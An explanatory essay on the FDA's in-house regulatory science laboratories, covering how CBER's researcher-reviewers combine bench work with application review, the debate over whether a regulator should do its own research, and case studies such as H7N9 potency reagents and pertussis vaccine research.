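# In-House Regulatory Science Laboratories at the FDA

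## What FDA's laboratories do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that regulates the safety of foods and cosmetics, the safety and effectiveness of drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and the public health effects of tobacco. It is best known for deciding whether new drugs may be sold, but it also runs laboratories. Their scientists do regulatory science, which is research that produces the tests, standards, models and knowledge needed to judge regulated products. Some of these scientists also review companies' applications, and others work in the same center as the reviewers. FDA also has a research center in Jefferson, Arkansas, that does not review applications.

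### How FDA judges a product

The company developing a new drug does the experiments. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the company first runs laboratory and animal tests to find out how the drug works and whether it is likely to be safe in people. It then submits an investigational new drug application to get FDA's permission to go further. With permission, it runs clinical trials in three phases, each with more people than the last, and compiles the results in a new drug application. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists FDA's three main concerns at that point: whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the labeling is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing methods are good enough to assure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

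A team of FDA reviewers divides up the application. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* outlines their roles. Statisticians check how the company ran its trials against the protocol and analysis plan, and analyze the safety and efficacy data. Clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and gets rid of the drug. Chemists, biologists and microbiologists examine the substance itself and the finished product. FDA also inspects the plants that will make the drug. The reviewers then either approve the application or send the company a complete response letter stating that FDA will not approve it as it stands.

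*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an older guide to the process, describes primary review as largely an attempt to confirm the company's conclusions, often by redoing or extending its analyses. A medical reviewer might check whether the drug works in a subgroup the company didn't analyze separately, or rerun the effectiveness test without patients the reviewer thinks should have been excluded. FDA usually expects two well-designed trials, so that one result due to chance or bias doesn't decide whether the drug is considered effective, though it may accept one convincing trial when a disease is rare. The agency and the company can still draw different conclusions from the same data, and so can two members of the review team.

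Reviewers reanalyze the company's data but do not produce it. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about CDER* says the agency "does not develop, manufacture or test drugs." That is right about where the evidence for an approval comes from, but too strong if taken literally. FDA laboratories test thousands of samples of medical products a year, and the agency says elsewhere that its drug center does "limited research" on standards for quality, safety and effectiveness. Biologics and devices go through other kinds of application, but the company still supplies most of the evidence.

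This arrangement is awkward when a product is really new. If the maker of a gene therapy has invented its own test of potency, the reviewer can check the arithmetic, ask for more data and send inspectors to the plant, but deciding whether the test measures the right thing is harder. Someone who has tried to build such a test may see problems that a careful reader of the file would miss, though a good reader with access to many companies' files might do just as well. For decades, FDA has acted as though a regulator can't fully judge work at the technical frontier without doing some of it, and it has built its laboratories for that reason.

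### The centers and their laboratories

FDA divides most of its work by type of product. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), counts six program centers under the commissioner. Three of them handle medical products for people:

- The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) is responsible for most drugs and, since 2003, for many therapeutic proteins.
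- The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) is responsible for vaccines, blood, and cell and gene therapies.
- The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) is responsible for medical devices.

The other three are the Center for Tobacco Products, the Center for Veterinary Medicine and the Human Foods Program. The National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), in Arkansas, is called a center but does not regulate any products. It belongs to the Office of the Chief Scientist, which Congress established in 2007 to oversee and coordinate FDA's in-house research and keep it relevant to regulation.

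All three medical-product centers have laboratories, and CDRH also has computer modelling groups. NCTR consists almost entirely of laboratories. One other large group of laboratories does routine testing. These used to belong to the Office of Regulatory Affairs, which ran FDA's field operations. In October 2024, according to FDA's *Office of the Chief Scientist Reorganization*, the agency moved the ones that test medical products to the Chief Scientist, who also oversees NCTR.

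In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, announced that it was canceling the lease on an FDA drug-testing laboratory in St. Louis. Within days, *FDA's St. Louis drug testing lab to remain open despite DOGE claim* (Al-Faruque, 2025) cited sources who said the laboratory would stay, and several former FDA officials defended its role in keeping marketed drugs safe. A wider reorganization followed, with a start date of October 1, 2026. The plan moves the centers' human resources, finance and information technology staff to a central office and ends field inspectors' specialization by product. Food Safety Magazine's *FDA to Centralize Administrative Functions, Generalize Inspectors* (2026) cites an internal announcement that the centers' roles will not change drastically. The article also reports that FDA will centralize "product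 review functions," which would be a drastic change, but it gives no details, and Al-Faruque's account of the same plan, *This Week at FDA* (2026), does not mention centralizing product review.

FDA pays for all this with budget authority, which is money Congress appropriates from general taxation, and user fees, which regulated companies pay and the law ties to specified FDA work. For fiscal year 2026, the Congressional Research Service puts budget authority at $3.428 billion and user fees at $3.641 billion. Fees cover about 73 percent of the human drugs program and none of NCTR's $72 million in funding.

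### Four kinds of laboratory work

"FDA research" refers loosely to several different activities. The Chief Scientist's report on 2024, which FDA issued in April 2025, has examples of all of them.

FDA's laboratories do **research** in the ordinary sense, investigating questions that nobody has yet answered. For example, FDA had long allowed brominated vegetable oil as a food additive, but questions remained about whether it was toxic. NCTR scientists studied its toxicity with FDA's food center and a division of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Their findings contributed to the conclusion that its use in food was no longer safe, and FDA revoked its authorization in July 2024. The final rule cites one of their publications.

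**Testing of products** has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a particular sample is what it should be. FDA has small satellite laboratories at four of the facilities where international mail enters the United States. In fiscal year 2024 they analyzed more than 1,200 samples, over three times as many as the year before. Three quarters of the parcels they analyzed broke the rules because they held unlabeled samples containing active drug ingredients, including fentanyl and morphine. Staff presumably pick out parcels that look suspicious, so this figure is a poor guide to the mail in general. FDA also tests some products before they are sold. For certain color additives, it analyzes a sample from every batch a manufacturer makes and certifies the batch only if its composition and purity meet the specifications.

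**Making standards** lets everyone measure in the same way. Hospitals use sporicidal products to kill bacterial spores, which survive many ordinary disinfectants. If two laboratories test these products differently, nobody can compare their results, and a weak product can look like a strong one. NCTR scientists contributed to a standard method for measuring how well the products kill spores and to a database of how well they work. Another kind of standard, called a reference standard, is a material with an agreed value, such as a known potency, against which other samples are measured.

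**Computer modelling** uses calculation to replace or extend experiments. In one project funded by the Chief Scientist's office, FDA scientists use AI tools to predict the antigenic evolution of respiratory viruses that could cause a pandemic (how the parts of the virus that the immune system recognizes will change). An accurate forecast could help show whether a vaccine will still match the virus by the time people receive it.

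In practice the four overlap. Nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, have turned up in counterfeit tablets. FDA's testing staff had to develop a fast screening method before anyone could look for them at remote sites, so the testing depended on research. With tattoo ink, testing served research. FDA scientists tested inks on the market to reach a general finding about that class of products. They found bacteria in nearly half of the permanent makeup samples and close to a quarter of the tattoo samples, including some labeled "sterile", and FDA issued guidance to manufacturers on avoiding contamination.

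Little of this work has to do with reviewing new products. The additive had been on the market for years, and the mailed fentanyl was not part of any product application. The work may still be well worth doing. In the same year FDA tested stockpiled drugs and other medical countermeasures to see whether they were still good past their expiry dates, extended the shelf life of about 866 lots, and by its own estimate saved the government more than $2 billion. But a laboratory can be very useful to the public without making reviewers better at judging a gene therapy. Whether in-house science keeps reviewers current depends a good deal on how close the laboratory is to them.

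### Where the laboratory stands in relation to reviewers

FDA has tried three arrangements.

Scientists at CBER are often what the center calls researcher-reviewers, who run or work in a laboratory and also review applications in the same field. According to FDA's *Science & Research (Biologics)*, the model is more than 75 years old. Researcher-reviewers mainly review what FDA calls chemistry, manufacturing and control, meaning how a company makes its product and tests each batch for quality. The two jobs are meant to inform each other. Researcher-reviewers see which problems recur in files from many companies and can study one in the laboratory, and using a technique at the bench teaches them how it goes wrong, so they can ask a company about it. CBER says the model makes reviews faster and better informed, but it offers no measurements to support this.

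CDER mostly separates research from application review, but both are done within the center, so reviewers can take questions to colleagues there. Its Office of Pharmaceutical Quality contains a research office with six divisions, which FDA's *Office of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists alongside three offices that assess product quality and one that assesses manufacturing. FDA's *Office of Pharmaceutical Quality Research* (2023) lists the research office's formal duties as laboratory research to support quality assessment and inspection, testing of drugs already on the market, advice and training on matters such as analytical methods and modelling, and rapid work in emergencies. The duties also include taking part in "relevant quality assessment," but assessing applications is chiefly the job of the other offices. CDER also has a Division of Applied Regulatory Science, which, according to FDA's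 *CDER's Regulatory Science Program Areas*, develops data and tools for problems that reviewers encounter while a company is developing a drug or seeking its approval.

NCTR is separate from FDA's review centers. FDA's *National Center for Toxicological Research Organization Chart* (2023) shows three offices under the director, for management, research and scientific coordination, and none for review. NCTR's staff also speak of the regulatory centers as separate from their own. In a transcript FDA published of a meeting of NCTR's Science Advisory Board, the official running the meeting thanked "the FDA regulatory centers" for taking part. The testing laboratories under the Chief Scientist are also outside the review centers, but their samples come from inspections, mail facilities and enforcement cases, so other people largely choose the questions they work on.

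These differences matter because a laboratory's questions or methods can drift away from what reviewers need or what industry currently does. A researcher-reviewer who drifts will notice, because next month's application will be about something else, but reviewing applications leaves less time for laboratory work. In CDER's arrangement, a laboratory avoids drift only if reviewers bring it their problems and it treats them as urgent. NCTR's scientists have the most freedom to pursue a hard question for years, but they get the fewest everyday reminders of what reviewers are stuck on.

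The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, proposes in its *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* to move the National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR) out of FDA and merge it with four other bodies into a new National Center for Chemicals and Toxins at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows the request for NCTR falling from $71.8 million to $56.3 million.

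## Three views on whether a regulator should do its own research

The proposal to move NCTR to the CDC reopens an argument that FDA's managers, its outside advisers and the drug industry have had since at least the 1990s. Some hold that a regulator can't do its job without its own laboratories. Others want FDA to spend its time and money reviewing applications. Still others want FDA to get its expertise from outside, through joint projects, staff exchanges, companies' data and early meetings with developers. Few people hold only one of these views. The committees that defended FDA's laboratories most warmly also criticized them and urged FDA to use more outside help.

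### The case for in-house research

In-house research at FDA is as old as the agency. FDA traces its origin to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry in 1906. The bureau soon set up a food research laboratory and encouraged its field laboratories to publish their findings.

The fullest defense of in-house research came in 1997 from a subcommittee of FDA's Science Board, the outside experts who advise the commissioner. Michael Friedman, a deputy commissioner, had asked how FDA could keep its decisions informed by current science. The members spent ten months on the question, interviewing managers and scientists and reading nearly 100 confidential letters from staff. They all agreed that FDA needs a strong research program of its own.

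Their argument was mostly about staff. Good scientists are more likely to join an agency, and stay, if they can do research there. They can recognize when a problem is beyond FDA's abilities, work out who might solve it, and judge outside advice. Scientists in industry will also treat them as equals. On this account, a laboratory can be worthwhile even if few of its findings matter to regulation, because it keeps people on the staff who know the field from working in it.

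FDA could instead pay universities to do the research. A majority of the subcommittee "rejected as specious" the claim that FDA could get most or all of its research this way at lower cost and still have it be timely, competent and free of conflicts of interest.

David Korn made the case to a wider audience the same year, in a *Science* editorial titled "FDA Under Siege: The Public at Risk." As the title suggests, Korn treated the pressure on FDA as a danger to the public as well as to the agency. Ten years later, another subcommittee cited the editorial and half a century of earlier reviews in the FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007). It found the same themes throughout: FDA needs high-quality science tied to its mission, outsiders keep finding fault with its science, and the agency keeps failing to make the changes they recommend.

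The 2007 subcommittee said FDA's scientific competence should match or exceed the applicant's. No agency could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because a company may have spent ten years on one molecule, while FDA reviews hundreds of products. A more reasonable standard is enough competence to find the weak point in an applicant's case, which requires far less than knowing everything the applicant knows.

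The subcommittee also argued that FDA must do much of its research itself because other agencies and industry can't or won't. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to study its own product but little reason to pay for a test that will help its competitors just as much. The FDA Science Board cited blood substitutes made from hemoglobin, for which FDA scientists developed better laboratory tests to predict how the products would perform in clinical trials. It also cited West Nile virus. According to the subcommittee, FDA developed standards and ran tests to protect the blood supply before others suspected that blood could transmit the virus. This work was useful, but the examples don't establish that nobody else would have done it, since the subcommittee described no attempt to get a university or another agency to try.

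CBER's leaders had the most at stake. BioCentury's *Zoon's appeal on research* (1998) recounts that in March 1998 CBER's director, Kathryn Zoon, asked the board of the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade group, to help prevent the collapse of the center's research. When FDA later planned to transfer therapeutic proteins to CDER, a former CBER division director warned the Department of Health and Human Services that reviews could take longer because staff would do less research, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS*. This warning is more useful than most statements on this side because it can be tested against actual review times.

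People state these views more confidently than the evidence supports. The 1997 subcommittee didn't visit individual laboratories or evaluate specific programs, and it relied heavily on the people whose work it was reviewing. It also didn't compare reviews by scientists who do research with reviews by those who don't. It reported hearing that FDA's research was uneven in quality and in relevance to the agency's mission, and that it was generally poorly managed. The members saw this as a reason to appoint a chief scientist with power over the research budget, though someone less sympathetic could see it as a reason to do less research.

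### The case for putting review first

Time that FDA scientists spend on laboratory research is unavailable for reviewing applications, and companies and patients have to wait for those reviews. Scientists also build careers by publishing, so they may prefer publishable questions to those that come up in reviews. Companies can spend far more than FDA on equipment and staff, so a government laboratory's methods may be out of date by the time reviewers rely on them.

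It is hard to find a company or trade group making that whole argument in public. Companies instead negotiated over money. In 1997, when the law on user fees was up for renewal, drug manufacturers won FDA's agreement that fees would stop paying for research. Finn's *Research By FDA Scientists Faces Fiscal Setback* put the sum at about $10 million a year. Gordon Binder, Amgen's chief executive, presented the industry's proposals to a Senate committee on behalf of BIO and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), according to BioCentury's *Details on PDUFA, FDA reform agendas* (1997). FDA warned that it would have to move almost 100 CBER researchers to desk jobs over five years, according to BioCentury's *Shaky science at FDA*.

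The companies objected to spending their application review fees on research, which is a narrower position than opposing the laboratories. A company can reasonably hold it and still think that Congress should pay for research. FDA's Bernard Schwetz replied that the research benefits industry directly. That may be true, but a benefit to the whole industry is a weak reason to charge the companies that happen to be filing applications.

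By 2002 the complaints were about CBER's speed. In Vivo's *An FDA Nominee, Biologics Reviews Move to CDER* gave the previous year's average approval time as 19.6 months at CBER and 16.4 at CDER. Companies also wanted written agreements with FDA on the design of their main trials, so that reviewers couldn't easily change their minds later. In five years CDER had signed more than 120 such agreements and CBER had signed one.

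These figures can't establish that laboratory work caused the delay at CBER, the center where reviewers also ran laboratories. The two centers reviewed different products, and the newer biologics may have been harder to review. Pharmaceutical Executive (2002) reported that manufacturers complained mainly about applications failing on the first attempt, a sign that CBER and the companies had not agreed during development on what the application needed. That failure of advice and management could also happen at a center with no laboratories.

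Companies also disagreed about the remedy. Warner, in *FDA Rewrites Rules on Biologics*, reported that they had pushed for years for the transfer to CDER because they generally believed products got through review more easily there. But some biotechnology executives told *Pharmaceutical Executive* privately that they had only wanted CBER to be better run. Manufacturers also worried that CDER's reviewers wouldn't fully understand the science. So some of CBER's critics valued the expertise that its defenders credited to the laboratories.

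Government officials have mostly shown their views on in-house research through budgets and reorganizations. Scientists told the 1997 subcommittee that research was among the first things FDA cut when money ran short. When the Trump administration laid off about 3,500 FDA employees in 2025, it largely spared reviewers and inspectors. Pink Sheet's *All US FDA Product Centers May Merge Under Planned Agency Reorganization* reported that a plan was circulating that spring to merge all of FDA's product review groups into one office. Janet Woodcock, a former head of CDER, and Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner, both attacked it. In Pink Sheet's *FDA Reorganization Proposal a Mindless Approach to Centralization, Woodcock Says*, Sharfstein objected that it would replace specialists with generalists. But the plan concerned review, not laboratories, and the proposal for NCTR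 would keep the center open at a new location with less money, so neither is an argument against regulators doing research.

### The case for outside expertise

Even the 1997 subcommittee conceded that FDA could not employ experts in every relevant field, and that it would be illogical to keep a large research staff ready for every issue that might arise. People who favor outside expertise build on this point. They argue that companies and universities already have the specialists and the equipment, so FDA should focus on reaching them.

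FDA also sees confidential data from competing companies, including data on failed products, that no laboratory can produce. In 2004 the agency launched its Critical Path Initiative to modernize how companies develop and test medical products. In the report that began the initiative, FDA argued that few other groups could see the whole of drug development, so it could work out why some products fail and others succeed, according to American Medical News (2004).

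Although the Manhattan Institute is a free-market think tank, *Prescription for Progress* (Goldberg and Pitts 2006), the working paper of its FDA task force, argued for collaboration and asked Congress to give FDA more money for it. Goldberg and Pitts were especially interested in biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood that show how a disease is progressing or whether a drug is doing harm. Companies had found many candidates, but establishing that one is reliable takes a lot of work, and no biomarker yet predicted liver damage. A single company may see too few cases of a rare side effect to tell whether a biomarker predicts it. Goldberg and Pitts wanted companies to pool their data through consortia, and suggested that FDA could require them to submit relevant trial data and tissue samples in a standard format.

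Their precedent was FDA's response to AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s, when the agency worked closely with companies on new ways to develop HIV drugs. Some of those drugs took as little as two years to develop. The case is encouraging but unusual, because patients were dying quickly and activists were pressing everyone involved to hurry.

European regulators relied more on outsiders. *Beyond Drug Regulation* (Fleming, 1996) described agencies with small staffs that hired academic consultants to write expert reports, and committees of outside experts that decided on approval. The consultants generally worked from summaries of the data, whereas FDA's own reviewers checked and reanalyzed the raw data. A regulator can evidently approve drugs without a large scientific staff, but Fleming did not compare results to determine whether it does so as well as one with a large staff.

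Early meetings with companies are the cheapest form of outside contact. In FDA's *Panel 1 Presentations* (2005), an agency speaker explained that the renewal of user fees ended the use of those fees for research but paid for more collaboration between FDA and companies during development. In the FDA Science Board's *Mission Possible* (2015), a later subcommittee argued that early and frequent consultation would prevent avoidable faults in applications and so speed review. It also wanted FDA to have more access to outside experts in emerging technologies. Yet it listed new laboratories among FDA's recent achievements, and the 2007 subcommittee called in-house research essential even though it thought FDA collaborated too little.

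Outside experts may not be independent, because the people who know most about a new kind of product often work for its maker or a competitor. The 1997 subcommittee thought the prevailing interpretation of the conflict-of-interest rules could hinder useful work with industry and universities, and suggested that FDA's parent department and Congress might be reading the rules too strictly. A looser reading would bring in more expertise, but FDA would then need staff who could tell when an adviser's judgment was biased toward an employer's interests.

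Collaboration also takes staff time. Goldberg and Pitts described an effort to find genetic variants linked to a dangerous heart-rhythm side effect. Duke University wanted electrocardiogram data and companies were ready to share it, but FDA lacked the resources to send its medical reviewers to the meetings, and progress stalled. Shared data is also limited to what someone thought to measure, so pooling it won't reveal a contaminant that no company has tested for.

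### Five questions that divide them

These positions rest on different beliefs about how laboratories, companies and legislatures behave, and some of those beliefs can be checked against FDA's history. The people quoted above rarely made explicit predictions, but their arguments imply the following.

| Question | If in-house research is indispensable | If review should come first | If outside expertise is better |
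|---|---|---|---|
| Does bench work improve review? | Reviewers who do research find more technical faults and resolve them sooner. | Their reviews are slower and no better than those of full-time reviewers. | Reviewers with early meetings and good advisers do just as well. |
| Does a separate research center drift? | It stays useful if it works closely with reviewers. | It follows its scientists' interests, and reviewers seldom use the results. | It stays current only if companies and universities share in its projects. |
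| Does industry adopt the regulator's methods? | Yes, because no single company would pay to develop a shared test. | Only when FDA requires it, since companies already have better methods. | Yes, when companies helped develop them. |
| Do the regulator's tests catch what companies miss? | Yes, especially where companies have little reason to look. | Rarely, and companies' own quality control would catch most problems anyway. | Sometimes, but companies, academics and foreign regulators find most problems first. |
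| Can the work be funded for decades? | Yes, if Congress accepts that good review depends on it. | No, because review wins whenever money is short. | More easily than in-house work, because partners share the cost. |

Approval times are the easiest evidence to obtain on whether bench work improves review, but they are easy to misread because a reviewer may finish quickly by knowing the subject or by missing a problem. A better test would compare reviews of the same kind of product before and after its reviewers stopped doing research. The 2003 transfer of therapeutic proteins from CBER to CDER comes fairly close to that.

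The value of a separate research center depends on whether reviewers or rule-makers used its findings, and whether they could have gotten them elsewhere. A long list of publications is weak evidence of this, because a center that had drifted away from the agency's regulatory work could still publish a great deal.

Adoption by industry is also ambiguous, because companies that want their products approved will use a test FDA asks for whether or not they think it is good. Adoption is better evidence of a test's quality when FDA can't compel it. The FDA Science Board pointed to FDA's laboratory work on lithotripsy, which breaks up stones in the urinary tract with shock waves. The work led to FDA guidance and eventually to two international consensus standards.

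It is easy to see when an FDA laboratory catches a contaminated drug, but harder to count the contaminants that FDA also missed, or to know how soon someone else would have found the one it caught. The most informative cases are those in which companies had already tested the product by the accepted methods and passed it.

The 1997 subcommittee looked back over four decades and found that many attempts to strengthen FDA's science had failed for lack of resources. That record supports people who expect application review to always be funded ahead of research, but it doesn't show whether the research deserved the money. A company notices at once when its application is late, while nobody in particular has a reason to complain if a test is never developed.

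## Biologics scientists who both research and review

If laboratory work makes people better at judging applications, the effect should be easiest to find at CBER, where many scientists do both. It is still hard to measure, because CBER has combined the two jobs for so long that there is no earlier period to compare with, and most of the people who have written about the results work there. Some evidence may come from outside scientists, who regularly inspect CBER's laboratories, and from FDA's 2003 transfer of some CBER products to CDER, which mostly keeps research and review apart.

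### An arrangement inherited from NIH

Federal control of biologics began with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which, according to FDA's *CBER Vision Newsletter* (2002), gave the organization now called CBER authority over biological products and responsibility for their safety. That organization developed within the government's medical research service, which became the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and moved to FDA only in 1972. If the researcher-reviewer model is more than 75 years old, as CBER says, it dates from the NIH period, and FDA inherited it rather than designing it to keep reviewers up to date. This may be why CBER still looks a bit like a research institute, with scientists who lead small groups, propose their own projects and present their work to visiting panels.

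Even with its own laboratories, FDA did not finish all of its review work. In 1973 it announced that it would review again the safety, effectiveness and labeling of every biologic licensed between 1902 and 1972. This review was only partly complete 34 years later, and an appendix to the FDA Science Board's 2007 report lists it among those that FDA left unfinished for lack of resources.

### What a researcher-reviewer does

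According to *CBER's Research Scientists* (FDA), the center has about 450 research scientists, and most of its research staff also review applications. The scientists work in groups under about 65 principal investigators, who each lead a research program. Elkins's *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits* lists 425 research staff and about 150 laboratories. Merkel's *Overview of CBER Research* lists 31 principal investigators in the vaccines office alone. Most of the center's employees do no research, however. Wilson's *Visioning CBER Research in 2025* (2016) put researcher-reviewers at about 20 percent of CBER's staff, and the center also employs full-time reviewers.

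These counts probably predate the job losses of 2025. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* reported that CBER's staff shrank by 14 percent between June 30 and September 30, 2025, as 325 people left and 101 joined. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, gave the same net loss, 224 people, but for the whole fiscal year. Both reports cover the entire center, so it is unclear how many researcher-reviewers left. In May 2026, FDA's organization chart for CBER still showed an acting director and acting heads of the therapeutics and compliance offices.

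Principal investigators propose their own projects, which must relate to products that CBER regulates. The projects range from basic biology to narrow technical problems. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation* (Kusinitz, Braunstein and Wilson, 2017) describes a narrow one. Some new treatments consist of live bacteria, and their makers must show that the product contains no harmful bacteria. Every company with such a product faces the same problem, because the helpful bacteria interfere with the test for harmful ones. CBER scientists therefore used viruses that kill only the helpful bacteria, so that any contaminant can grow until standard methods can detect it.

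According to Elkins, these scientists' reviews of chemistry, manufacturing and control cover the scientific rationale for the product and the early evidence that it works, the production methods and facilities, the quality control tests, and the laboratory assays used in clinical trials. Their bench experience therefore helps them mainly in judging whether the company can make the product consistently and measure it properly, and much less in judging whether patients in the trial got better.

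For biologics, though, manufacturing is often the harder part to judge. A company can't sterilize a product made of living cells, so it has to keep contaminants out from the start. It may not know exactly how the product works, which makes it hard to choose a potency test. Kusinitz and colleagues concede that neither regulators nor companies know which measurable properties of stem cells predict how patients will do. CBER scientists have been looking for such properties. In one study, they photographed stem cells three days after prompting them to turn into bone. The cells' shapes predicted the results of a 35-day test of mineral formation with more than 90 percent accuracy. A test like that could save weeks in checking a batch, although cells that form mineral in a dish may not heal a patient.

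Researcher-reviewers also carry out inspections, help run advisory committee meetings and public workshops, and contribute to guidance for companies. Bench experience is perhaps most useful during inspections. An application describes how the company intends to perform a technique, but an inspector can watch the staff perform it, and one who has used the technique will know where people tend to cut corners.

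### How CBER tries to prevent drift

Scientists who choose their own projects can easily drift toward whatever interests them. FDA's *Strategic Plan for Regulatory Science and Research* (2012) describes several checks CBER has against this. Each office sets research priorities after consulting its managers, researcher-reviewers and full-time reviewers, and after looking at products that companies are developing but have not yet submitted. The full-time reviewers' advice is especially valuable because they have problems to solve but no research program of their own to promote. Every researcher-reviewer files an annual progress report with plans for the coming year, and managers use it to judge the work's relevance, productivity and quality before they allocate funding. Colleagues also review the work of researcher-reviewers in senior federal pay grades.

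In 2015 CBER hired the consulting firm McKinsey to examine how it managed this work. The consultants held 40 interviews and nine focus groups with people at or close to CBER, and ten more interviews with similar institutions. Participants said the model worked well and improved both review and research. But according to Wilson, the consultants also thought CBER could improve how it set priorities, oversaw projects and tracked research money.

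CBER responded by creating a Regulatory Science Council to set research goals for the whole center and a Resource Committee to plan budgets. Each year, reviewers from CBER and other FDA centers rank all new projects and a quarter of existing ones as high, medium or low. The rankings are advisory. CBER also asks whether it can make a unique contribution, which is a good test, since a project that a university would do anyway is hard to justify. The center-wide goals are a weaker check. One of the four adopted in 2016, to prepare for future challenges by investing in emerging science and technology, seems broad enough to cover almost any respectable biology project.

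The main outside check is a site visit to each laboratory unit every four years. These visits are CBER's version of the rigorous, periodic peer review of scientists and programs that the 1997 subcommittee had asked FDA for. Principal investigators send a panel of outside experts a written account of their progress and plans. The panel then spends a day or two hearing presentations and interviewing people. It comments on the quality and relevance of each investigator's science, what the investigator has produced since the last visit, where the research is going, and how well the investigator runs the laboratory and mentors staff. An FDA advisory committee can accept the panel's report, amend it or send it back.

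Managers use the final report to review individual scientists' progress and decide who gets resources, although Merkel adds that this depends on resources being available. CBER also tells panels to allow for each scientist's regulatory workload, so that someone who spent a year on an urgent application doesn't seem unproductive compared with a professor.

A panel like this should be good at spotting outdated methods because its members work in the same fields, but they are less likely to know which questions are holding up reviews. CBER's full-time reviewers would know, but they help set priorities and are not on the panels, so a scientist could satisfy a panel with excellent papers that no reviewer uses.

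### Three results from the bench

CBER's work on H7N9 influenza is a fairly clear example of laboratory research informing regulatory decisions. CBER supplies manufacturers with reagents to test the potency of each batch of flu vaccine before release. To make one of these reagents, its scientists normally grow the vaccine strain in eggs, use an enzyme to cut off a surface protein, and inject the protein into sheep, whose blood then contains antibodies that recognize it. This method worked poorly for the new H7N9 viruses that emerged in China in 2013. CBER scientists then used a technique they had developed earlier, in which a different virus carries the gene for the surface protein into cells, and the cells make harmless particles that resemble the flu virus. They boosted the sheep with these particles instead. According to Kusinitz and colleagues, the resulting antibodies significantly improved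 the batch test.

Without a good reagent, neither FDA nor the manufacturer could have measured the vaccine's strength reliably. The technique was available because CBER's laboratories had already developed it, which supports the argument for keeping a varied research program. A contractor or another government laboratory might also have solved the problem, but unless it happened to have already developed something similar, it would have had to start after the outbreak began.

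A second case involves protein drugs. Patients sometimes make antibodies against such a drug, which can stop it working or cause a dangerous reaction. CBER and CDER drew partly on CBER's laboratory and computer studies when they wrote guidance telling companies to assess this risk. CBER scientists later studied vatreptacog alfa, a version of a natural clotting protein with three small engineered changes. Patients had used the parent drug for two decades without reports of such antibodies, but some patients in a late-stage trial of the new version made them, and its development ended.

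To learn why only some patients reacted, the scientists looked at HLA proteins, which display fragments of other proteins to the immune system and differ from person to person. All 11 patients with antibodies to the altered fragments had at least one HLA protein that bound tightly to a fragment containing the engineered changes, so the changes probably caused the reaction. But 44 percent of the patients without antibodies also had an HLA type that matched fragments of the drug. A screening test based on HLA type would therefore be better at identifying people who are safe than people who are at risk, because many of the patients it flagged would never react. The researchers also did the analysis after the trial had failed, so it is not yet known whether a company could use the method to identify the problem in time.

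In the third case, the science is good but less directly linked to any decision. The United States replaced its old whooping cough vaccine in 1997 with one that caused fewer side effects, and cases then rose to nearly 50,000 in 2012. CBER scientists developed a way to study the disease in baboons and found that the newer vaccine kept the animals from getting sick, but that vaccinated animals could still carry the bacteria and pass them on. The older type of vaccine cleared the bacteria from the nose and throat significantly faster. The finding is important and concerns a vaccine that FDA regulates, but Kusinitz and colleagues present it as a guide to designing a better one, which is normally the job of companies and universities. Someone who thinks FDA should stick to judging products could reasonably say this research drifts from that job, while a defender could say that CBER will need this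 knowledge when a company submits a new whooping cough vaccine.

The 2007 appendix falls between these views, recommending that FDA leave basic research to NIH, universities and similar organizations and continue applied work such as developing and validating analytical methods. By that standard, the H7N9 work clearly belongs at FDA. The baboon work is harder to classify because it began as an investigation of a licensed product and became a study of how immunity to the disease works.

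### What outside scientists concluded

CBER had an outside review of its whole research program in 1998, the same year that Zoon asked the biotechnology industry for help in saving it. The next one from the FDA Science Board, *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017), came almost two decades later. The subcommittee members received the 1998 report as background, but the 2017 review doesn't discuss the 1998 recommendations or whether CBER had followed them, so it can't be used to judge whether the center had improved.

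The 2017 subcommittee called the researcher-reviewer model "extraordinarily effective" and credited it with helping CBER recruit and keep scientists. Its members were particularly impressed by the blood office, which had published 296 peer-reviewed papers and brought in more than $19 million of outside funding in five years. They also praised the office for producing a reference standard that helped manufacturers validate tests of donated blood for Zika virus.

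They had more doubts about how CBER chose its research. Individual branches and offices seemed to set most priorities, and the members couldn't tell how these related to any center-wide view of what companies would submit next. They recommended a process for the whole center to look ahead, find gaps in its expertise and decide whether to fill them with its own research or with outside partners. They also thought CBER, whose research is supposed to keep it current, should know more about products before companies ask to test them in people, including products from university laboratories.

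Some of the gaps in CBER's research were in the fastest-moving fields. The subcommittee told CBER to improve its research on gene therapies that use adeno-associated virus, a small virus that can carry a gene into a patient's cells. It also wanted better ways to count the virus particles in a dose and better tests for genetic damage from the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The chair directed a university gene therapy center, so the members may have examined this area more closely than others. Even so, having laboratories had evidently not been enough to keep CBER's research current in every important field it regulated. The subcommittee recommended more depth in those fields and did not suggest that CBER give up research.

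The members who examined the vaccines office recommended that it not limit its consideration of new outside techniques to assays its own investigators could carry out. FDA scientists could adopt a technique if it was useful to them, but they shouldn't have to. Defenders of hands-on expertise seldom mention that reviewers who trust only what works in their own laboratories could hold back a company with a better method, in which case the research would make the regulator less current.

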